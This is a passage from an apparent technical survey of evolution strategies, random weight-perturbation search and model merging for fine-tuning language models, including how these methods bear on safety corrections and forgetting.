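The worst case assumes that every direction is as sharply curved as the sharpest one. Malladi and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker one. Let H be the matrix of curvatures of the loss. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and its effective rank is

r = tr(H) / (greatest curvature)

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its effect on the loss depends on the sum of the curvatures. Malladi and colleagues proved that if the effective rank stays below r around every point training passes through, the slowdown depends on r rather than d. In the calculation above, the factor becomes (r + N + 1)/N. Suppose 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 3 billion have a curvature of 0.00000001. The effective rank is then 100 + 30 = 130, and with 30 perturbations the slowdown is about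 5 instead of 100 million.

Malladi and colleagues say that measuring the effective rank of a large language model takes too much computation, so their evidence is indirect. Their two-point method worked on models of up to 66 billion weights, and training fewer weights did not make it much faster. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning succeeded with fewer than 200 adjustable parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13. These fine-tuning studies show that good solutions exist within small sets of directions, but they don't measure how much harm movement in all the other directions does, which is what effective rank concerns.

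Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, extended the idea to models of different sizes. They suppose that improvement depends on a small set of "stiff" directions, that most directions are nearly flat, and that the number of stiff directions does not grow in proportion to the model's size. Many different random changes can then help, because only their components in the stiff directions matter.

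One test of whether larger models need larger populations used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and 240 randomly changed copies of each. The copies were scored on school mathematics, science questions and sentences with ambiguous references. With σ = 0.0003, the improvement of the best of N copies over the original flattened at about 30 to 40 copies for every model size. If larger models needed larger populations, their curves should have flattened later.

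The flattening itself is weak evidence because the gain from testing more copies always levels off, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 only 2.25. The improvement that the best of 30 copies still made on the largest model is more informative. If all 7 billion directions were as curved as the stiffest, the loss from curvature would probably have cancelled the gain. Liang and colleagues did not measure the full set of curvatures.

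The same theory predicts that performance can peak and then decline during training, because the stiff directions soon reach good values while noise keeps building up in the flat ones. Liang and colleagues saw this with both ES and GRPO on a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on 100 mathematics problems. They reproduced the pattern in a simple mathematical model with 128 weights, 16 of them stiff, where larger populations reduced the late decline. A population that seems large enough early in a run may therefore be too small for a long one. They note, however, that other mechanisms could also contribute to the decline in real models, such as drift from one region of good solutions to another.

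### Learning from copies that are all worse

The search can improve a model without finding a copy that beats it. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Sudoku and Countdown with 30 copies per round and counted how many copies beat the current model. A substantial share did at first. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero, but the model kept improving. The same happened with an image classifier with 60,000 weights.

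In a space with billions of dimensions, the perturbations all have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by a similar amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between better and worse directions. Dailey and colleagues checked this by applying the same 300 perturbations at different lengths. Perturbations that scored relatively well at one length also tended to do so at others, even at lengths where every perturbed model scored worse than the original.

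They also derived how far one update moves in each direction. It moves a distance of at most about α along the gradient, and about α·√((d − 1)/N) sideways. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times larger. The expected gain per round is approximately

ΔR ≈ α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + ½·σ²·tr(Q²) + s²/σ²) − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)

where Q is the matrix of downward curvatures of the reward and s measures its jitter, the small jumps in score that occur over distances much shorter than a perturbation. If σ is too small, jitter hides the difference between directions. If σ is too large, curvature does. Dailey and colleagues observed both effects on Sudoku. With σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, more copies beat the current model than with σ = 0.001, but training was slower.

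Jitter also makes the best-of-N results harder to interpret. With σ = 0.0003, some of the best copies may have scored well on the fixed set of questions by chance. If so, their directions would not be worth following.

Only the last term of the formula depends on the population size N, so once N is large enough to make this term small, more copies bring little further gain. This effect is the most direct explanation of why 30 copies can be enough, as in the Sudoku run, where the gain per round levelled off at about that number. The last term also grows with the square of the learning rate, so a run with larger steps needs more copies.

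The study comes from the same laboratory as the original ES experiments. A separate group, Hoy and colleagues, derived the same split between useful and sideways movement and found that the total drift of ES-trained models was within a few percent of that of a random walk.

The formula is limited for safety corrections because Q describes only the curvature of the reward being trained. A direction that is flat for Sudoku may not be flat for refusing harmful requests. A search can therefore improve the reward while the sideways movement damages behaviour that the reward does not measure.

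*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. It proves that, with a limited population, most of the update is perpendicular to the best direction, and it calls direct ES "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. The geometry is right, but a nearly perpendicular update is ineffective only if the perpendicular part lowers the reward. The results of Qiu and colleagues show that it often does not, at least when the model is pretrained.

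### How many copies a reward needs

The required population also depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between copies. Malladi and colleagues used one mirrored pair per step, while Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026), Cho and Han attribute much of this gap to the type of reward. Malladi and colleagues mostly scored the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which changes a little with almost any change to the weights. Qiu and colleagues scored finished answers. When each answer is either right or wrong, two mirrored copies often get the same number right. The pair then has "zero advantage" and gives no direction for updating the weights.

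Cho and Han estimate the probability of such a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4π·B·p₀·(1 − p₀)·(1 − ρ))

Here B is the number of questions, p₀ is the share that the model answers correctly, and ρ is the correlation between the two copies' results on the same question. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on 16 school mathematics problems, p₀ was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424:

q ≈ 1/√(4π × 16 × 0.466 × 0.534 × 0.576) ≈ 0.19

Cho and Han tested 200 pairs and found that a fraction q = 0.190 of them tied. If the pairs are independent, the chance that all N pairs tie is q^N, which is 3.6% for two pairs, so two are enough for a 95% chance of at least one usable direction. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, the formula's prediction differed from the measured rate by 0.02 on average, and no combination needed more than five pairs.

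Search may be harder for safety objectives because the desired behaviour can be rare at the start. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmful requests and ρ is 0.5. The formula is inaccurate for such rare events, but by direct calculation, about 86% of pairs tie with 16 requests, so about 20 pairs are needed for a 95% chance of at least one usable direction. With 200 requests, about 31% of pairs tie, and three pairs are enough. More pairs may be needed in practice because a single usable direction may be a poor one.

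By the formula, two pairs should usually be enough, but they fail in practice, and ties cannot explain why. Cho and Han trace the failure to normalisation. With two pairs, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, whether the original difference was one answer or ten. They trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights on school mathematics and on classifying questions. Accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases with normalisation, but without it improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on mathematics.

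Normalisation also lengthened the steps. By the figures above, a typical difference in accuracy between two copies is about 0.13, so scaling it to 1 makes the step about seven times longer. Cho and Han kept the learning rate the same in both conditions, so a lower rate might also have prevented the collapse. Their result still shows that a failure with two pairs can come from the settings rather than the number of weights.

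Ba and colleagues, who found normalisation helpful, used larger populations. On school mathematics, their model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with a population of 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. Their models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. The smallest model therefore needed the largest population, the reverse of what classical theory predicts.

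Another way to reduce the computation needed is to use more of the information from each round. Standard ES reduces each copy's results to one average, although the results also show which problems each copy solved. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to give difficult problems more weight and to repeat problems that only a few copies can solve. Averaged over five models, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.07% with standard ES to 73.53%, compared with 73.26% for GRPO. DART-ES also took 15–50% less time per step than GRPO. It improved on standard ES for a 14-billion-weight model too, but the gains are modest.

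### Scoring many copies at once

Even if a larger model does not need a larger population, each copy takes longer to run. In ordinary ES, each copy also has its own full set of weights. A graphics processor works efficiently when it uses each number it loads from memory for many multiplications, but it can use these weights only for the copy they belong to.

EGGROLL, the method in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoids this with the low-rank noise described in the previous section. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, the noise is E = ABᵀ/√r, where A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. (Here r is the rank of the noise, not the effective rank of the curvature.) A layer with input u then computes

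u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)·(uB)Aᵀ

The first product uses the same weights for every copy, so the processor can compute it for all copies in one batch. Only the second part differs between copies, and with r = 1 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it takes about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than the first. Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of the speed of running the unaltered model in batches, which is about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES with large populations.

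Each update to a weight matrix sums the rank-r noise from N copies, so its rank can reach N·r, up to the matrix's full rank. Sarkar and colleagues used enough copies for a full-rank update. With 30 copies and r = 1, the update to each matrix would have a rank of at most 30.

EGGROLL makes very large populations practical. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model's weights were 8-bit integers, which are awkward for backpropagation. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional transformer. The transformer was a weak baseline because it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive optimisers that are standard for transformers. Training from scratch needed large populations, so small populations may suffice in fine-tuning because pretraining has already produced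 weights that tolerate noise.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the expected ES update approaches the true gradient as d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d and the objective is smooth near the current weights. The proof concerns the average over infinitely many copies, so it does not give the error of an update estimated from 30. Fine-tuning also seems to violate these conditions. If the reward were nearly linear over the length of a perturbation, about half of all copies would score higher than the original, but Dailey and colleagues found that almost none did later in training.

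### Searching fewer numbers

The other way to reduce the cost is to make d small. In ESSA (Evolutionary Strategies for Scalable Alignment), CMA-ES searches over a compressed adapter. An adapter, here of the widely used type called LoRA, is a small add-on that changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices B and A. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, proceed as follows:

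1. Train adapters for the attention layers with ordinary gradient descent on worked examples.
2. Split each adapter matrix into fixed directions and singular values, the numbers that set the strength of each direction.
3. Let CMA-ES propose a population of changes to the largest singular values.
4. Score each resulting model on the task, update the search distribution, and return to step 3.

Rank-16 adapters on four matrices in each of a model's 28 layers have 28 × 4 × 2 × 16 = 3,584 singular values, counting those of A and B separately. In their comparison with GRPO, Korotyshova and colleagues searched only the top 40%, which would be about 1,400 numbers. CMA-ES can easily store a covariance matrix for that many numbers.

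Populations of 192 worked better than 96, but increasing them to 400 or 608 helped little or not at all. Adapters of rank 4 to 32 also did better than those of rank 64, as expected if search gets harder with more dimensions. Korotyshova and colleagues applied the method to models of up to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics with a 7-billion-weight model, it reached 80% accuracy in under 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50. They ran GRPO with only four responses per group, so a better-tuned baseline might be faster. Using 16 times as many processors cut the time from about 290 minutes to just under 80, which is well short of the near-linear speed-up they describe.

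ESSA trains its adapters by gradient descent before the search begins, so the method as a whole isn't gradient-free. The search can then only strengthen, weaken or reverse directions learned in that training, and cannot add a correction that lies outside them. Adjusting these directions may be enough if the training examples already contain the desired safe behaviour and only its strength needs to change.

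Theory supports smaller searches even under a weaker restriction. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts the search to matrices of a fixed rank and gives an error bound whose main term depends on the number of free dimensions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 8 has about 65,000 free dimensions, 256 times fewer than the full matrix has entries. Like the classical results, this is an upper bound, so the practical gain could be much smaller than 256-fold if the effective rank of the full model is already low.

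### Mixing existing models

Model merging reduces the search even further. It starts from several models that engineers have fine-tuned from the same original weights θ₀. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is the "task vector" of model i, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T

The search adjusts only the coefficients α, one for each of the T models or one for each model and layer. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI popularised evolutionary search for choosing these coefficients in 2024, when they combined a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls a shared starting point the most important condition for success. Models fine-tuned from the same weights stay close together, which limits how much worse their average can be than the individual models.

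In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods also passed on misalignment along with useful skills. They generated synthetic safety data and added it to the data used to choose the merging coefficients, including in an evolutionary search. The merged models then combined the skills of the original models with safer responses. The evolutionary search could maximise safety like any other skill, without a gradient through the safety score. The method still needs at least one safe model to start from, because changing the coefficients cannot create a behaviour that no combination of the models has.

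More recent work has mainly reduced the computation that the search needs. *αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) searches for the coefficients on a small model and then applies them to a larger one from the same family. The rank correlation between how different sets of coefficients performed on the two models was 0.90 for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, but only 0.58 for one pair of image models. On language models, the transfer made the search up to 20 times faster. None of the four language tasks tested safety, and a high correlation in average accuracy does not guarantee that a large model will refuse the same requests as a small one.

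*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) instead reduces the computation needed for each score. The MERGE³ method estimates a model's performance from a small selection of test questions, using statistical methods developed for human exams, and reduces the computation for evaluation by a factor of up to 50. This is riskier for a safety objective, because the failures that matter may be too rare to appear in a small selection.

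### The scale reached by late 2026

The table compares the methods by the number of values they search and the size of the largest model each was tested on. For EGGROLL, that model comes from the tests by Kaya and Hashemi described in the previous section.

| Method | Numbers searched | Copies scored | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing of the underwater vehicle's controller | 1,185 | up to 700 in total | 1,185 |
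| Two-point estimates, Malladi and colleagues | all weights | 2 per step | 66 billion |
| Standard ES, Qiu and colleagues; Hayes and colleagues | all weights | 30 per round, 15,000 in a Countdown run | 32 billion |
| EGGROLL | all weights, with low-rank noise | up to 1,048,576 per round, on a small model | 14 billion |
| ESSA | about 1,400 in a 7-billion-weight model | 192 per round in the main runs | 32 billion |
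| Mixing coefficients, Huang and colleagues | one per model, or one per model and layer | depends on the merging method; search runs on a smaller model | 4 billion |

Some copies take more compute to score than others. Each candidate for the underwater vehicle required thousands of short simulations of a tiny network, while each ES copy in the Countdown experiment had to generate answers to 200 problems. A two-point step only processes existing text, which takes much less compute than generating new answers. This partly explains why Malladi and colleagues could work with larger models, but their usual loss requires a known correct answer. A safety objective that scores the model's own responses requires generating them first.

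## Choosing among random copies of a pretrained model

Evolution strategies combine random changes from many copies of a model over hundreds of rounds. If random changes improve a large language model often enough, a search could instead make one round of copies and keep the best. Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of MIT tested this in *Neural Thickets* (March 2026) and found that random search could compete with reinforcement learning. Later studies suggest that most of the gain comes from taking a vote among many copies, which is less useful to an engineer who wants one corrected set of weights.

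### RandOpt

Gan and Isola call their method RandOpt. It works as follows:

1. Draw N random seeds and give each a noise level σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Add each seed's noise to the pretrained weights and score the resulting copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K seeds whose copies scored highest.
4. For each new question, let all K copies answer and return the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. With 2,000 copies spread over 200 processors, a search took 3.2 minutes.

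Gan and Isola tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on seven tasks: four kinds of mathematics, Python programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Original, voting" means the unchanged model answers each question many times and only its most common answer is scored.

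| Task and model | Original | Original, voting | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 12.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Countdown, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 64.8 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.9 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
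| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 82.9 | 81.4 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

RandOpt beat GRPO in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and task. But RandOpt took a vote among 50 answers per question, while GRPO gave only one answer. When ES also used 50 votes, it beat RandOpt in 26 combinations, including GSM8K on all six models.

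Gan and Isola report that every method had the same training budget, but the settings they list do not quite match. In their formulas, one unit of computation is the number of weights times the length of a response. RandOpt used 2 × 5,000 × 200 = 2 million units, and ES, with 30 copies over 167 rounds, used about the same. PPO used 14 × 600 × 128 = 1.1 million, roughly half as much. GRPO used 13.1 million if its batch size of 1,024 is the number of questions, or 1.6 million if it is the number of responses.

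### How often a random copy beats the original

The central claim of *Neural Thickets* is that good copies become more common as models grow. Gan and Isola define the density of improving copies as the probability that a random copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[F(θ + σε) ≥ F(θ) + m]

One experiment used 500 random copies of each Qwen2.5 model, with σ = 0.001. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that improved by at least five points also rose with size. Applying RandOpt to untrained networks left accuracy near zero at every size, so the results depend on pretraining as well as the number of weights.

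This is the most direct evidence that random search gets easier in larger models, and it fits the theory that most directions in a large model are nearly flat. However, if the noise only moved scores randomly above and below the original, about half the copies would still match or beat it. The rise from 0% to 60% therefore mainly shows that large models tolerate noise that damages small ones, and only the part above 50% suggests that random changes tend to help.

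Gan and Isola also call the copies specialists, because those that improve most on one task often do worse on others. They measure specialization as one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, and find that it rises with model size. But rankings based on luck would also be uncorrelated, so a high value does not prove that the copies have distinct skills.

### One copy or fifty votes

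Voting accounts for about half or more of RandOpt's gain. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) compares RandOpt's original results for the best single copy and for a vote among 50 copies. On GSM8K, the original Qwen2.5 1.5B model scored 58.8%, the best copy 67.9% and the vote 76.4%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the corresponding scores were 43.2%, 48.5% and 59.7%. On both benchmarks, the best copy did slightly worse than a vote among answers from the unchanged model.

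Part of RandOpt's gain comes from formatting. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5 3B, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points came from questions where the original model had the right number but wrote it in a form the strict answer checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. It left every weight unchanged and added noise to the logits, the scores a model gives all possible next tokens. Each "copy" had its own fixed random preference for some tokens over others. The selection and the vote stayed the same. With 1,000 copies, logit noise raised OLMo 3 7B's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise raised it to 74.7%. In a larger comparison using the original code and 5,000 copies, the two kinds of noise were statistically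 indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

For strong models, even the selection step may be unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unchanged OLMo model for each problem and chose the final answer by vote. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for their version of this baseline, which made RandOpt look much better than plain voting. Selection did help a weaker model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which scored 33.2% on Countdown with RandOpt and 24.9% with plain voting.

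*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly reports that, on two mathematical optimisation problems, ordinary randomness in token choice led to better solutions than random noise in the weights.

With K = 50, voting also takes 50 times as much computation for every question. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. The copies could vote on whether to refuse a request, but not directly on the wording of a long reply.

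Distillation trains one model to imitate the group, which avoids running every copy for each answer. Gan and Isola generated 25,000 responses with the best 50 copies and fine-tuned the original model on the harder examples. On GSM8K, the single model reached 74.9% with 1.5 billion weights and 84.3% with 3 billion, two or three points below the group's vote. *Iterative RandOpt*, their July 2026 follow-up, repeated the sampling and distillation four times and raised OLMo 3 7B to 92.9%, while ES levelled off just below 89% on the same budget. But distillation uses ordinary gradient training, so the full method is not gradient-free.

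### Searching for one strong copy

Cendra and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether a better search method could find one copy good enough to use alone. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate, favouring those whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. Such models work poorly in billions of dimensions, so the researchers drew 64 random directions and searched only for the best way to mix them and the best noise level. They limited this search to 200 candidates and RandOpt to 1,000.

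The table shows how many points the chosen copy gained over the original, first on the questions used to select it and then on separate test questions. The figures are averages over five to ten runs.

| Task and model | RandOpt, selection | RandOpt, test | Bayesian, selection | Bayesian, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 8.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 13.6 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 2.9 |
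| Countdown, 3B | 13.7 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 7.3 | 4.6 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | – | – | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 5.3 | −1.2 | 5.8 | −0.6 |

Bayesian optimisation matched or slightly beat RandOpt with a fifth of the candidates. Its lead was smaller than the variation between runs, except on the smallest Countdown model. Both methods gained much more on the questions used to choose copies than on the test questions. On MATH-500, the chosen copies were worse than the original model.

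Cendra and colleagues then tested all 200 candidates from one GSM8K run. Among the weaker candidates, those with higher selection scores also tended to have higher test scores. Among the top candidates, selection scores rose from about 80% to 88% while test accuracy stayed at about 68%. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the accuracy of both the worst and the best run by about 2.5 points.

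One run found an unusually good copy of the 3B model, which scored 34.5% on Countdown, compared with 19.7% for the average run and 15.5% for the original model. Repeat searches did not find it again, even over the same 64 directions. Strong single copies may therefore exist but be too rare for a search of this size to find reliably.

### The replication on 18 models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search in November on 18 models with up to 27 billion weights. For each model and noise level, they drew 300 copies, scored them on 32 questions, and tested the best 20 on 64 new ones. They called a copy an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions. The expert fraction is the share of the 20 that met this standard.

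On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, with an average expert fraction of 0.20. Eight models account for nearly all of that average, and the other ten had fractions of 0.03 or less. A fraction that low could be luck, because if a copy and the original both have a true accuracy of 70%, the copy will still score 80% or more on 64 questions about 3% of the time.

The expert fraction did not rise steadily with model size. It was 0.87 for a model with 3 billion weights and another with 9 billion, but only 0.12 for the largest. This is compatible with the rise in density that Gan and Isola measured, because the expert fraction covers only the best 20 copies and a strong model has less room to gain 10 points. Still, an engineer cannot count on finding a much better copy just because the model is large.

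The search did far worse on nine other behaviours. Four were answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, and in bullet points. The other five were copying the input, returning its last word, repeating it only under a condition, applying a letter cipher, and applying a lookup table. The average expert fraction was 0.013. Experts appeared in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and only for bullet points, copying and conditional repetition.

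The models could learn the missing behaviours through gradient training. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state for every input. This produced some French, pirate and grumpy answers, though far from perfectly. They then measured how far they could rescale and rotate the trained vectors before losing half the effect. Random search found experts in 17% of the combinations that tolerated the largest changes and in none of those that tolerated the smallest, so random search seems to work only where a behaviour is easy to hit by accident.

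### Selecting copies for safety

None of these studies selected copies by a safety score. Refusing harmful requests is a way of responding rather than a problem with one right answer, so it resembles the nine behaviours at least as much as it resembles mathematics. If small changes to the weights easily disrupt refusal, random copies would rarely improve it. A copy chosen for its mathematical ability could also be less safe than the original. Liu and colleagues use random noise to find the layers where a small change weakens safety training most, so some random copies probably refuse harmful requests less often.

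Another problem is that the copy with the best score may just be lucky. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to 20% of harmful requests, and the noise changes which requests it helps with but not how many. An engineer scores 1,000 copies on 50 requests each. An average copy helps with ten of them, but the luckiest will typically help with only two, giving it a measured unsafe rate of 4% when its true rate is still 20%.

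Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the copies had a true unsafe rate of 15%, it would have a 1.4% chance of helping with two requests or fewer, so the engineer would almost certainly pick a different copy. Larger tests reduce the error slowly. With 200 requests per copy, the lowest measured rate would typically be 11.5%, and with 500, about 14%. The example treats the copies' mistakes as independent. Real copies share many mistakes, so luck affects their relative scores less, but Dufour and colleagues still saw a best copy gain 11 points on the selection questions and only 2.4 on the test.

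The usual remedy is to test the leading copies again on new questions. *Self-WSP* (2026), a study of language models that edit their own weights, screens the random edits it uses for comparison on 128 questions, rescores the best eight on 512 new ones, and tests only the winner. In the example above, retesting eight copies on 512 new requests would reduce the amount by which luck lowers the best measured rate from 16 points to about 2.5. A final test on a third set of requests would remove the remaining bias. The second stage could also check protected behaviour, as ISAR does, and reject any copy that became safer by refusing ordinary requests.

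## Damage to other abilities, and how it is limited

A copy found by random search is only one perturbation away from the original model. Evolution strategies (ES) add up hundreds of updates and can move the weights much further, so abilities that the score does not measure may suffer. Similarly, repaired classifiers can misclassify images they used to get right. In language models, researchers call this loss of abilities catastrophic forgetting. Several groups measured it under ES in 2026 and disagreed about how serious it is, partly because their settings moved the weights by very different distances.

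### Forgetting during Countdown training

Abdi and colleagues reported the problem in January 2026, and the ACL conference published their study in July as *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 200 Countdown problems and tested saved versions of the model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

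After 500 rounds, the ES model's weights had drifted about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes, but they tested forgetting with only one model, one training task and one other ability.

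Their GRPO runs also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs, which the ES runs lacked. The penalty is probably not the main reason for GRPO's stability, because Hoy and colleagues switched it off and GRPO still caused little forgetting.

### Why the weights wander

Consider a weight that has no effect on the score. Each ES update still moves it by about α/√N, but in a random direction, because its noise is unrelated to the scores. In the next round it takes another random step, and nothing pulls it back. This is a random walk, and over T rounds the squared steps of all d weights add up to

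E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²·T·d/N

A typical weight therefore moves by α·√(T/N). Neither the task nor the noise level σ appears in the formula.

Hoy and colleagues tested the formula on Qwen3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights. They trained it on four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. After the first task, the formula gives √(0.00075² × 100 × 4 × 10⁹ / 30) ≈ 87.

| After training on | Drift predicted by the formula | Measured drift, ES | Measured drift, GRPO |
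|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The prediction is within 1% every time, although it uses no information about the tasks. The model would have drifted almost as far if the scores had been random numbers.

ES and GRPO also changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Yet when Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions, the blends performed about as well on the four tasks as the original two models. Both solutions therefore seem to lie in one broad region of good weights, where most of the change ES makes has little effect on the trained tasks.

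The weight changes can still affect other abilities. Hoy and colleagues moved the weights along each method's direction and tested general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval). The ES direction did about as much damage as a random one. The GRPO direction did more damage over the same distance, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES does.

Over the four tasks, MMLU accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Models trained with ES also lost some of what they had just learned. Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after the first task to 64.9% after the fourth, though the final figure varied a lot between runs. In a single run on Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. With GRPO, Countdown accuracy held up on both models. Running ES for 300 rounds per task instead of 100 did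 more damage to performance on earlier tasks, so Hoy and colleagues recommend stopping early.

### Evidence that large drift can be harmless

Ba and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in August 2026. Their ES models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, but showed no general forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics (GSM8K), then tested them on five other benchmarks, including science, programming and common sense. With ES, the average accuracy of single answers changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points.

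Ba and colleagues also reset the smallest weight changes to zero. Resetting about 78% of the changes altered accuracy on the trained task by less than half a point in all four models tested. They conclude that the gains come from a small subset of larger changes, so most of the drift has little effect.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a random walk, the changes to the weights follow a bell curve, and the largest 22% account for about two-thirds of the squared distance. Keeping only those changes would also keep about two-thirds of any weak signal spread evenly over all the weights. A model could therefore keep much of its gain after the reset even if every weight contributed equally. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, resetting 79% of the changes reduced the drift by only a sixth. Ba and colleagues also report the reset's effect only on the trained tasks, so the experiment does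 not show whether the small changes had damaged other abilities.

### Why the studies disagree

Ba and colleagues suggest that the earlier result reflects overfitting to a small training set. Their runs used all of GSM8K instead of 200 problems, scored sampled answers, and used half the learning rate and fewer than half as many rounds. The learning rate and the number of rounds both have a large effect in the random-walk formula.

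A third study helps separate these explanations. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on 200 Countdown problems with populations of 30, 128 and 256. The table applies the formula to all four studies. The number of rounds for Ba and colleagues is calculated from the size of GSM8K and their batch size.

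| Run | Rounds T | α | N | Predicted movement of a typical weight | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | 500 | 0.0005 | 30 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag about 10% below its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 100 | 0.00075 | 30 | 0.0014 | MMLU −0.5 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 400 | 0.00075 | 30 | 0.0027 | MMLU −3.7 points |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | 500 | 0.0005 | 30 | 0.0020 | −5.2 points over six tasks |
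| Schweighofer and colleagues | 500 | 0.0005 | 128 | 0.0010 | −0.6 points |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | 500 | 0.0005 | 256 | 0.0007 | +0.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | about 230 | 0.00025 | 32 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points over five tasks |

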